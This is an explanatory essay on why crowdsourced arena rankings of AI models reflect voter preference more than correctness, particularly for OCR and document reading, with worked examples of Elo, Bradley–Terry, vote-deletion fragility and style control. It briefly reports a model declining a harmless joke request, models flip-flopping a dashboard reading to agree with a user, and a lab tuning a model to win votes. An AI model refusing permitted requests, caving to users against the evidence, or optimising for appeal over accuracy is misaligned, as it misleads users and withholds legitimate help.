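# Why crowdsourced arena rankings are a weak measure of model correctness, especially for visual and OCR tasks

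## What an arena is and what its ranking would need to show

In AI testing, an arena is a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same input and vote for the one they prefer. The site combines the votes into a ranking. The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now called Arena and ranks models on text, code, images, documents and much more. Other companies have since built arenas for narrower tasks, including reading text from scanned pages.

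Most older tests of AI models score answers against an answer key, and a model's mark is the share it gets right. An arena has no answer key. Visitors bring their own questions and decide which answer is better, so a high rank mainly means that people often chose the model's answers. People who consult the rankings may want to know whether the model is right more often. The difference matters much more when a model reads the amount due on an invoice than when it writes a poem.

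### One battle

A bookkeeper might upload a scanned invoice to an arena and ask for the supplier's name and the total due. The computer stores the scan as a grid of coloured dots, not as letters. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns such an image into machine-readable text, and some programs do only that. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can transcribe the invoice and also answer a question about it.

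In a battle, the site picks two models, sends both the same scan and question, and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. Suppose the total on the invoice is $4,178.50. Answer A is a tidy table with the supplier, date, invoice number and a total of $4,718.50, which has two digits swapped. Answer B is a single sentence giving only the correct total. The bookkeeper can vote for A, vote for B, call a tie, or mark both as bad.

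*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out this format, describes the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons as meant for people who are unsure. Voters who cannot choose after one round can also keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The procedure has changed little since. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, tells visitors to vote for the response they prefer, and the site draws new models after each vote.

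Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, because a response that identifies its model breaks the anonymity.

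The ranking uses only two facts from each battle: which two models met and how the vote went. A statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, turns many such results into one number per model, the arena score. If the bookkeeper liked the table and voted for A, the ranking counts that win exactly like one from a voter who checked both answers against the invoice. No step requires anyone to enter the figure $4,178.50. Once somebody has checked that figure against the invoice, it is the ground truth, the verified right answer for scoring a model's answer.

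### The main arenas and why people watch them

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from some 90,000 users by January 2024. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company in April 2025, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Users could upload images from June 2024. LMSYS, the group then running the site, counted more than 17,000 votes in the first two weeks (*The Multimodal Arena is Here!*, 2024). By 13 March 2026, the resulting Vision board had 694,202 votes and covered 102 models. A separate Document board, for questions about PDF files that users upload, launched the same month.

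Two smaller arenas deal only with visual input. OCR Arena opened on 21 November 2025, according to its launch page on Product Hunt, *OCR Arena* (2025). Extend, which sells document processing, built it to let people upload any document and compare VLMs with specialised OCR models. Roboflow, which makes computer vision tools, added an arena to its model playground in September 2025. Visitors upload an image, write a prompt and vote before learning which two models answered.

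Arena is by far the largest. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes across all its boards. By the end of June, Arena was reporting more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. The Vision board's 694,202 votes are only about 1% of either vote total.

Model makers pay attention to the rankings because they help sell models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena positions when they launch a model. It also put Arena's annualised revenue at $100 million, from selling labs and other companies detailed analyses of how models fare with Arena's users. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series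 B* (2026).

Developers also enter unreleased versions of their models in battles under codenames, and according to Arena's FAQ, visitors' feedback can influence which of those versions go forward. If voters reward something other than correctness, their votes can therefore affect the products as well as the leaderboard.

Buyers use the boards to choose models, and Arena has made that easier. Since March 2026, the leaderboards have shown each model's price and the amount of text it can take in next to its score, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). The same post invites readers to check the Document board for "the best models for understanding and analyzing documents". On Product Hunt, OCR Arena's makers go further and tell visitors to "compare accuracy" and then vote. A firm that needs to process 50,000 invoices could reasonably read such a board as a ranking of which models make the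 fewest mistakes.

### Preference, correctness and usefulness

Preference is which of two answers a voter chooses, for whatever reason. The voter may choose an answer because it is right, or because it is longer, friendlier, better laid out, or closer to what they already believed. Correctness is whether an answer agrees with the facts, or with what is in the image, regardless of who likes it. B's total was correct before the bookkeeper looked at it, and it would still have been correct if every visitor to the site had voted for A.

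Preference also differs from correctness in that it compares two answers, whereas correctness is a property of each answer on its own. One answer can therefore win the vote when both are right or both are wrong.

The third notion, usefulness, is how far an answer helps the person do what they set out to do. It differs from correctness, since a perfect transcription of the invoice is of little use to someone who only wanted to know whether the bill is overdue, while a summary that gets the supplier's fax number wrong may serve perfectly well. Arena's *How It Works* asks people to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which comes closest to asking about usefulness. But people vote before they pay the bill or file the return, so the vote captures how useful an answer looks at that moment. The bookkeeper who picks the table with the wrong total has chosen the answer that looks more useful,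 but it will turn out to be the less useful of the two when the payment goes out $540 too high.

An arena could ask its voters to judge correctness. NVIDIA runs a comparison tool that hides model names and has annotators choose on a scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". It tells them to judge answers to image questions on correctness and completeness. Annotators can still make mistakes, but they are at least judging whether the answer is correct.

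Usefulness also varies from buyer to buyer, which a single ranking cannot reflect. When OCR Arena launched, Simon Liang, a developer building a receipt-scanning app, commented on Product Hunt that the model he used ranked quite low there, although it had done about as well as the arena's best over almost 5,000 of his own scans. He credited this partly to a good prompt. One developer's impression from one kind of document proves little, but it is common for a buyer to need a model for one job, while the ranking averages over everyone's.

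For many requests none of this is a problem, because no correct answer exists. In one example from LMSYS's post on the image arena, a visitor uploaded a picture and asked for a joke about planes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a pun about wing men, while Claude 3 Haiku declined, saying such a joke might be insensitive. In another, a visitor asked for a rating of a logo, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 8 out of 10 while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it 3 out of 10. No fact about the logo determines which rating is right. For jokes, stories, designs and the tone of a letter, the aim is to measure what people prefer, and asking many of them is the proper way to do it.

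The same post has a case of the opposite kind. A visitor uploaded a photograph of a car's dashboard and asked how fast the engine was turning. Claude 3 Opus answered 1,650 to 1,700 revolutions per minute. It changed its answer to 1,000 when the visitor objected that the needle was on the 1,000 mark, and to about 1,500 when the visitor asked whether it was sure. GPT-4o first answered zero, then 1,658 (the clock on the same dashboard read 16:58), then agreed to 1,000, and finally went back to zero, with the engine off. These readings can't all be right, and counting votes would not show which one is, if any.

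Many requests mix taste and fact. In a summary of an invoice, the wording is a matter of taste, but the amounts are either right or wrong. Other requests have a right answer that nobody has established. Chiang and colleagues built an arena partly for this reason, since they argue that a definitive ground truth is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish for many complex tasks. They also object that the closed questions in fixed tests miss how people use chatbots, and that published questions leak into the training data for new models. Both are good reasons to want live questions from real people. The argument from missing ground truth is much weaker for an invoice, because the right total is printed on the page and a person can find it in a few seconds, but nobody in the arena has the task of writing it down.

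Arena now treats human preference and factuality as separate products. When it announced its October 2026 funding, the company said it had expanded from evaluating human preference to also measuring factuality and models' ability to carry out tasks.

### From "ranks higher" to "is more often correct"

Many readers infer that if model A ranks above model B, A's answers are more often correct. Whether a ranking supports that inference depends on the kind of votes behind it.

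Suppose models A and B read the same 100 invoices. A gets the total right on 90 and B on 85, and both are right on 80. That leaves 10 that only A gets right, 5 that only B gets right, and 5 that both get wrong. A's lead of five comes entirely from the 15 invoices on which exactly one model is right. On the other 85, voters can't choose the more correct total, because both models are right or both are wrong.

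People still vote on those 85 invoices. Suppose voters always choose the correct total when only one answer has it, but otherwise choose by appearance and prefer B's answers 60% of the time. B then gets 51 of the 85 votes and A gets 34. On the other 15 invoices, where correctness decides, A gets 10 votes and B gets 5. B wins by 56 to 44, even though it read fewer invoices correctly. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any two models that mostly succeed and fail on the same inputs.

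So the inference needs more than sharp-eyed voters. It rests on four premises:

1. The rating summarises the votes faithfully. If voters on the whole choose A's answers over B's, A gets the higher arena score, and the gap between the two is more than chance.

2. Voters favour the correct answer when they can identify it. The bookkeeper who sees that the table has the wrong total votes for the plain sentence anyway.

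3. Voters usually can identify it. The bookkeeper looks at the invoice again, finds the total and notices the swapped digits.

4. Nothing else differs between the two sides. Whatever else can win votes, from the look of an answer to the time it takes to arrive, is equal for both models or evens out over many battles, and the A that people vote on is the same A that they can later buy.

If all four hold, a higher rank does mean more correct answers. If one fails, that conclusion no longer follows, but the ranking may still be right for another reason. A lab with more money and better researchers may well produce a model that both reads scans more accurately and writes more agreeably. Votes for the writing would then put the more accurate model on top. This agreement depends on the two qualities improving together, and a developer can improve the writing without improving the reading.

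## How votes are turned into ratings

Arenas use methods borrowed from chess and sports to turn battle results into a ranking. These methods are needed because some models have fought far more battles than others, and a model can beat its strongest rival and still lose to a weak one. Whether a rank is a sign of correctness depends first on whether the resulting scores summarise the votes faithfully. They mostly do, though the order of the top few places is much less certain than a numbered list makes it appear.

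### Elo ratings and the order of votes

Chatbot Arena's first leaderboard, in May 2023, used Elo ratings, a chess method that updates both players' scores after each game. The method starts with a prediction. If "gap" is A's rating minus B's, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as one half, so if nobody drew, the expected score would be the chance of winning. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena: Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings*, computed the first leaderboard from 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B led with 1169 points and Koala-13B came second with 1082. The formula gave Vicuna a 62% chance of beating Koala.

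After the vote, the method moves A's rating towards the actual result, S:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The organiser chooses K, which sets how far one result can shift a rating. With K = 32 and both models at 1000, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points for a win, and the ratings become 1016 and 984. Unexpected results change ratings more. A model with a 400-point lead gains only 3 points if it wins but loses 29 if it is beaten.

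If B wins the second battle, A loses 17.5 points because it was the slight favourite, at 54.6%. A finishes on 998.5 and B on 1001.5. Each has won once, and B is ahead only because it won last. Longer winning runs make the gap much larger. If A wins ten battles in a row and B then wins the next ten, B ends up about 130 points ahead. The formula then makes B a 68% favourite, even though each model has won ten battles.

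In chess this is intended, since players improve and decline and recent games better reflect their current strength. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of the votes contains no information about it. Chiang and colleagues found that their ratings varied considerably and tried to find a K that kept them stable while still letting new models rise quickly. They eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and computed ratings for each. This stabilized the scores, but the uncertainty ranges from the shuffles were too wide. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes a comparison of four rating methods in which Elo's rankings also depended heavily on the chosen settings.

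Chatbot Arena stopped using Elo in December 2023. An arena has every vote in one place and can calculate ratings from all of them at once, whereas chess federations need a method that anyone can apply after each game.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The replacement, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each AI model one fixed strength and predicts every result from the difference between two strengths. If A's strength is a and B's is b,

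P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The curve has the same shape as Elo's, but the arena chooses the strengths that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. Unlike in Elo, the order of the votes doesn't matter. If two models have faced only each other and each has won ten of twenty battles, they get equal strengths regardless of which won first. If model A has instead won 60 of 100 battles against model B, the best fit is a difference in strength of ln(60/40), or about 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A wins.

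With more models, one set of strengths must fit the results from all the pairs. Say B has also beaten C in 60 of 100 battles, and A and C have never met. B's lead over C is again 0.405, so A's lead over C is 0.81, which gives A a predicted win rate of 69% against C. This indirect evidence lets an arena rank 102 models without collecting many votes on each of the 5,151 possible pairs.

The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row of data with one column per AI model. The value is +1 for the first model in the battle, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. The program tries different strengths for the models and adds up a penalty for every vote, which is small if those strengths made the actual result likely and large if they made it unlikely. A result with a predicted chance of 90% adds 0.11 to the total, and one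 with a predicted chance of 10% adds 2.30. The program keeps the strengths that give the lowest total.

Strengths such as 0.405 look odd on a leaderboard, so arenas rescale them. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, a purely cosmetic step that puts the numbers in the range of chess ratings. The factor of 400 applies to strengths in base-10 logarithms. For the natural logarithms in the formula above, the factor is about 174, so a difference of 0.405 becomes about 70 points.

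The basic model has only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions the alternative of leaving ties out. Statisticians also have models that treat a tie as a third kind of result. If A beats B 60 to 40 and another 100 battles end in ties, A leads by 70 points when ties are left out. Under the half-win rule, the record becomes 110 to 90 and the lead shrinks to 35 points.

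The arena also has to estimate how much of a score is due to chance. One way is the bootstrap, in which a program draws votes at random from the full list, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new list is as long as the old one. Some votes are repeated and others left out. The program then fits the strengths again and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of a model's scores gives its confidence interval. When Chiang and colleagues switched methods, the average ratings and the order hardly changed, but the intervals became much more sensible, with wider ones for new models that had few votes. Arena's current ranking code, which LMArena published as open source, uses a faster method that calculates the intervals directly from a formula.

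### What a 39-point lead means

On the Vision board of 13 March 2026, the first model had 1288 points and the eighth had 1249. The 39-point gap gives the first model an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 0.556, against the eighth. Without ties, voters should prefer the first model about 56% of the time. A tie counts as half a win, so ties lower its share of outright wins. If a third of the battles ended in ties, it would win about 39 out of 100 and lose about 28.

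| Opponent's place | Opponent's score | Gap to first place | Predicted win rate of first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1279 | 9 | 51% |
| 8th | 1249 | 39 | 56% |
| 25th | 1210 | 78 | 61% |
| 50th | 1158 | 130 | 68% |
| 102nd | 883 | 405 | 91% |

An opponent halfway down the board still gets nearly a third of the votes. Arena has since added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, but points convert to win rates the same way for any scores on this scale.

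The first model's lead over the eighth is small but probably not luck. The board's margins of error put the first model between 1280 and 1296 and the eighth between 1240 and 1258, so the ranges do not overlap. Using direct battles alone, it would take roughly 300 to distinguish a 56% win rate from an even one, and almost 6,000 to confirm the first model's 51% win rate against the second.

A rating or win rate can't be converted into an error rate. The first model might read the image correctly in 12 battles out of 100 where the eighth misreads it, win all 12, and split the other 88 evenly, which would give it a 56% win rate. The same win rate could occur if both models made exactly the same mistakes and 56% of voters preferred the first model's layout.

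### A scale without a zero

Adding 500 points to every score would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the votes determine the scores only up to an added constant, which somebody has to choose. Chatbot Arena set it by giving one reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1114.

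If every model on a board misread the total on every invoice, visitors would still vote, perhaps for the tidiest table, and the regression would still rank the models from first to last. If every total were then corrected but the votes stayed the same, no score would change. A model with 1288 points could therefore be the best of a hundred whether all of them read excellently or all were useless.

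The "both are bad" button can't lower both models' scores, because within a battle one model's gain is the other's loss. So if every model halved its errors and the votes kept splitting as before, the scores would not change. Scores from two boards aren't comparable either, since 1288 on the Vision board and 1288 on the Document board come from different questions and different opponents. A mark of 90 out of 100 on a test with an answer key has none of these problems, because it measures a model's answers against the key, whether or not any other model takes the test.

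### What the fit takes for granted

Giving each model one fixed strength is a strong simplification. A VLM that reads printed invoices perfectly and handwriting badly gets a single rating for both, and that rating depends on how many visitors uploaded each. Each model's strength is also treated as constant while votes are collected, although companies can change the models they host without telling anyone.

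The formula has no term for the voter, so all voters are interchangeable. If half of them choose A over B 80% of the time and the other half do so 30% of the time, the fitted preference is 55%, which matches neither group. Disagreement between voters can also produce a cycle. If a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like this. If each pair of models had the same number of battles, the fit would rate all three equally and predict an even split for each pair, although voters actually split two to one.

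Votes also have to be independent. If a bookkeeper votes on fifty invoices from the same supplier, those votes provide far less evidence than fifty independent votes would. A confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

Finally, the odds must depend only on the gap between the two strengths. They should not change, for instance, if the two answers swap sides. Since March 2026, Arena has turned some ordinary chats with one model into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the left-hand answer, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term to the regression for each effect, to estimate it separately from the models' strengths. Arena's terms for length and formatting work in the same way.

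### A test with near-copies

If only the gap between ratings matters, odds multiply along a chain of models. In the earlier example, A beat B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beat C at the same odds, so A must beat C at 2.25 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024.

There is reason to expect trouble when rating closely related models from votes. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu described a choice between two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them on the few details in which they differ, so the slightly better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. The choice between either recording and a quite different piece is a matter of taste. AI models also come in families of similar models, such as dated versions of one model or small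 and large models of one generation.

Before looking at any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labelled the related pairs of models: 17 were versions of one model, 49 were different sizes within a generation, and 119 were from the same lab but different generations. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model with an added multiplier for each kind of pair, which scales the gap between the two models' strengths. They set the multiplier for unrelated pairs to 1.

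With ties left out, the multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena does, shrinks the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025, on newer models, showed an effect in the same direction.

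The product rule fails for related models, but this barely changes the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points and no related pair swapped places, mainly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The failure matters more when comparing two related models, as a firm does when deciding whether to upgrade to a new version of a VLM, because the scores make the two look closer than they are in direct votes. Using direct votes between the two models avoids the problem, and in the researchers' simulations about 260 votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

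The product rule is the two-option form of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same regardless of the other options. Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test the axiom itself. Bakshi and colleagues tested it by having four language models judge sets of two and three answers. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer, and the odds of choosing the unrelated answer over it rose by about 10%. Under the axiom, those odds should not have changed. When they compared choices within the same prompt, the effect was much smaller and could have been zero. The evidence against the axiom is therefore weaker than the evidence against the product rule, and it comes mainly from language models acting as judges.

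### Deleting a handful of votes

A ranking can follow correctly from the votes and still depend on very few of them. Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination is infeasible, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effect, and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

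On a Chatbot Arena data set of 57,477 votes, deleting just two (about 0.003%) moved first place from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In both deleted votes, one of these previews had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect on the ratings, much as a chess player loses more points after losing to a weaker opponent. MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* quotes the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick, as saying that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention, although nobody can know.

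Rankings from image votes were somewhat more robust, with 28 deletions out of 29,845 votes, or 0.09%, needed to change the leader. MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, required 92 out of 3,355, or 2.7%, when human experts judged the answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions made the difference. That may be so, but MT-bench also included only six models, and the top two can easily be further apart when there are so few.

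The result is less serious than it sounds. When two models are practically level, their order is nearly arbitrary, so a tiny change in the data should be able to flip it. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more fragile when score gaps were small, and in the same check on basketball, removing only 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. They also searched for the most damaging votes to delete, rather than deleting votes at random.

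Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, provide evidence for this reply and some against it. They studied the effects of deleting votes, adding votes and flipping the winner. On the same Chatbot Arena data, flipping three votes changed the leader. Their search needed five deletions where Huang and colleagues had needed two, so these counts depend partly on the method and are best read as upper limits. But thirty random changes barely affected the overall order, and even the thirty most damaging flips left a rank correlation of about 0.985 with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

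A stricter test, which is harder to dismiss, required the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval to end up above its neighbour's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply overtaking the neighbour, but often still very few. Among the 29,849 image votes, deleting 4 let the 15th model overtake the 14th, and deleting 43 put its whole interval above the 14th's. The intervals in this test are a simplified version of the ones that arenas publish, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Waiting for intervals to separate does make a ranking more reliable, but a few dozen odd votes can still mislead the reader, and careless or dishonest visitors can supply that many.

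### What intervals and rank ranges cover

Arena now shows two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's place in the order of scores. The rank spread, which LMArena introduced in November 2025, gives the best and worst places the model could hold given all models' confidence intervals. Arena defines the best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

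On the March Vision board, the leader's spread ran from 1 to 4 and the eighth model's from 5 to 16. These spreads are a much better guide for a buyer than "first" and "eighth", because they show that four models could plausibly be the best at winning votes and that the eighth could really be the sixteenth. However, Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap, so the leader counts as tied with the fifth model (spread 2 to 10) even though the leader's score interval lies entirely above the fifth's.

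More votes narrow the intervals. A Vision model with 81,858 votes had a margin of 6 points, and one with 1,333 had a margin of 16. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on a board. Under the same policy, the regression reweights votes so that uneven pairing does not bias the scores.

The intervals show how much the scores might have differed by chance with another batch of votes from similar people who asked similar things and judged in the same way. They don't account for biases that all batches share. If visitors reward long answers or miss swapped digits, collecting more votes measures the resulting bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

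In the earlier example of two models reading 100 invoices, model B read fewer totals correctly than model A but won 56 of the 100 votes because its answers looked better. The 95% interval for B's win rate runs from 46% to 66%, which is too wide to show that voters prefer B. If B won the same share of 10,000 votes, the interval would narrow to between 55% and 57%, and B would almost certainly rank above A, even though A is more accurate.

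## Why the preferred answer is not always the correct one

How much an arena ranking reflects correctness depends on how often exactly one of the two answers is right, how often voters notice, and what they base their votes on otherwise. A small formula shows how these factors interact, and votes from real arenas give a rough idea of their size.

### A small model of one vote

The earlier example of 100 invoices assumed that voters never miss an error. The following illustration, which uses invented numbers, allows for missed errors.

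Two AI models, A and B, answer a question that has one right answer. A is right with probability a and B with probability b, independently of each other. (These are accuracies, not Bradley–Terry strengths.) When exactly one answer is right, the voter notices the error with probability d, the detection rate, and votes for the right answer. In all other cases the voter chooses based on style, meaning everything about an answer except its correctness, and picks A with probability s.

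Only A is right with probability a(1 − b), and only B is right with probability (1 − a)b. That makes A's win rate

s × (1 − d[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]) + d × a(1 − b)

The first part covers the battles that style decides. The second covers those in which only A is right and the voter notices.

Suppose model A is right 95% of the time and model B 90%. In 9.5% of battles only A is right, and in 4.5% only B is. In the other 86% both are right or, very rarely, both are wrong. If voters notice every error and style favours neither side, A wins the 9.5% and half of the 86%, or 52.5% of all battles. That puts A about 17 points ahead on the usual arena scale. B makes twice as many errors as A, yet the lead is less than half the 39 points between first and eighth place on the March Vision board.

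If voters notice only 30% of the errors, and choose A's answers 40% of the time when they judge by style, A's win rate falls to about 41% and its rating is about 62 points below the less accurate model's. The table also shows the results of changing only one of the two assumptions.

| Detection rate (d) | A's share when style decides (s) | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 52.5% | 17 |
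| 30% | 50% | 50.8% | 5 |
| 100% | 40% | 43.9% | −43 |
| 30% | 40% | 41.2% | −62 |

In the third row voters catch every error, and A still ends up 43 points behind. Rearranging the formula explains why:

A's win rate − ½ = d(a − b)/2 + (s − ½)(1 − d[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b])

The first term is what A gains from being more accurate, which can never exceed half the difference in accuracy, or 2.5 percentage points here. The second term is what A gains or loses through style. If voters prefer B's style 60–40, A loses between 8.6 and 10 points. Even with perfect detection, B takes the lead once voters prefer its style in more than about 53% of the battles that style decides.

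This problem gets worse as models improve. If model A is right 99% of the time and model B 98%, B makes twice as many errors. But even voters who caught every error and had no style preferences would give A only 50.5% of the wins, a lead of about 3 Elo points.

Real models tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so their errors aren't independent. Fewer battles then have exactly one right answer, so voters decide slightly more battles on style. The accuracy term doesn't change, because it depends only on a − b and d. The formula also leaves out ties and assumes that voters who notice an error never choose the wrong answer, though some would if the error were small and the answer otherwise much better. The detection rate depends on what the voter knows and how visible the error is.

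### Arena's mathematics votes

Many mathematics questions have one right answer, so we can use them to check this picture against real votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 135,634 votes on 53 models that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. From the 8,035 prompts in the mathematics category, GPT-5.2 picked out 2,773 with a definite, checkable answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then each judged whether the two responses in a battle were correct, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which both judges agreed.

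In 23% of these battles, exactly one response was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time, well above chance. They failed to choose it in about one case in four, even though they could in principle have checked the answers. The mistakes occurred with complex formulas and with calculations that need precision, such as square roots and the discounts and taxes that bookkeepers also look for on invoices.

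Voters can pick the right answer 74% of the time while noticing fewer than 74% of the errors, because someone who notices nothing still picks the right answer half the time if style favours neither side. Under that assumption, the vote model gives a detection rate of about 48%. The 48% who notice the error choose correctly, and half of the other 52% do so by luck, which makes 74%. The figure is rough because Jung and colleagues don't say how many of the remaining 26% were ties rather than votes for the wrong answer. If many were ties, voters noticed more of the errors.

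Some of the labels will also be wrong, because AI models produced them, and wrong labels make voters look less accurate than they are. The filtering probably makes voters look more accurate. It removed 630 battles on which the two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed, and those questions are likely to be hard for voters too.

Even in mathematics, voters often chose between two correct answers. Both responses were correct in 67% of battles, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. Correctness could not have decided these roughly 800 battles. They outnumber by more than two to one the roughly 365 in which voters picked the only correct response.

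Voters often pick a winner even when the two replies barely differ. The same data set has over 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, although the two replies were often nearly the same.

### What a correlation of 0.71 supports

Jung and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference in the mathematics battles. They don't state what they ranked, but it was most likely models, which they rank by accuracy elsewhere. This correlation is the best argument in their data for trusting the votes. If accuracy and win rates both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, it means that votes and accuracy put about three quarters of model pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance.

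Votes mostly misorder models that are similar. Among 53 models, some are far better at mathematics than others, and almost any sensible measure would separate those. But a buyer usually chooses among a few models near the top, where differences in accuracy are small and style can easily outweigh them. For example, minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics by votes, but fourth by accuracy. A buyer who chose it for mathematics would have got a very good model, but passed over three that were more often right.

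*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar correlation in a quite different setting. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and the chatbots then took standard tests and competed in a small arena. Their progress on the tests had a correlation of 0.73 with their human ratings. The chatbot that scored best on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, placed eighth of ten with voters.

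The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days of training. Human ratings mostly rose, but test scores barely moved, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.19. With only ten chatbots, that is too weak to show that larger gains in ratings go with smaller gains in test scores. But the result illustrates how two qualities can be highly correlated across models even when improving one does little for the other. A lab can also work on likeability alone, as Meta did in 2025 when it entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation.

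### What else wins votes

If voters often choose between two correct answers, something other than correctness must guide them. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to identify six recurring differences in how responses explained mathematics, and to tag every response for them: conciseness, elaboration, rich structure, step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and engaging with the user. When both responses were correct and voters still chose a winner, the two shared fewer of these traits than random pairs did, with an average overlap of 0.3 against 0.5 (shared traits divided by all traits that either response had). So voters seem to pick a winner when one explanation stands out from the other.

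The data are much weaker evidence of which kind of explanation wins. Among the winning responses, 50% were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had rich structure. Concise and elaborate are nearly opposites, and without the same percentages for the losing responses, we can't tell whether any of these traits attracted votes. Some visitors probably want a one-line answer, while others want to see the working.

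*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports how strongly voters' choices across Chatbot Arena as a whole were associated with various traits of the answers. More structured formatting scored 0.17 and greater verbosity 0.16, while being more factually correct scored 0.11 and making more confident statements 0.10. Correctness counts, but less than formatting and length. One benign explanation is that two answers differ in formatting far more often than in correctness, so formatting has more chances to affect the vote.

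At the other end of the list, answers that admitted limitations or uncertainty did slightly worse, at −0.05. This is a problem for reading documents, because if a digit on a scan is smudged, the most useful answer flags it as unreadable, but a confident guess may well win the vote.

### Style control

Arena's main remedy is style control, which *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) introduced in August 2024. Style control estimates how much voters reward length and formatting, then ranks the models as if their answers did not differ in either. It has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues.

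The method adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + g₃x₃ + g₄x₄)))

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each g is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The regression estimates the coefficients and the strengths together, from the same votes.

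For length, the difference is

x = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A 20-token difference gives an x of 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40. The method then rescales each feature so that one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference, counts as 1.

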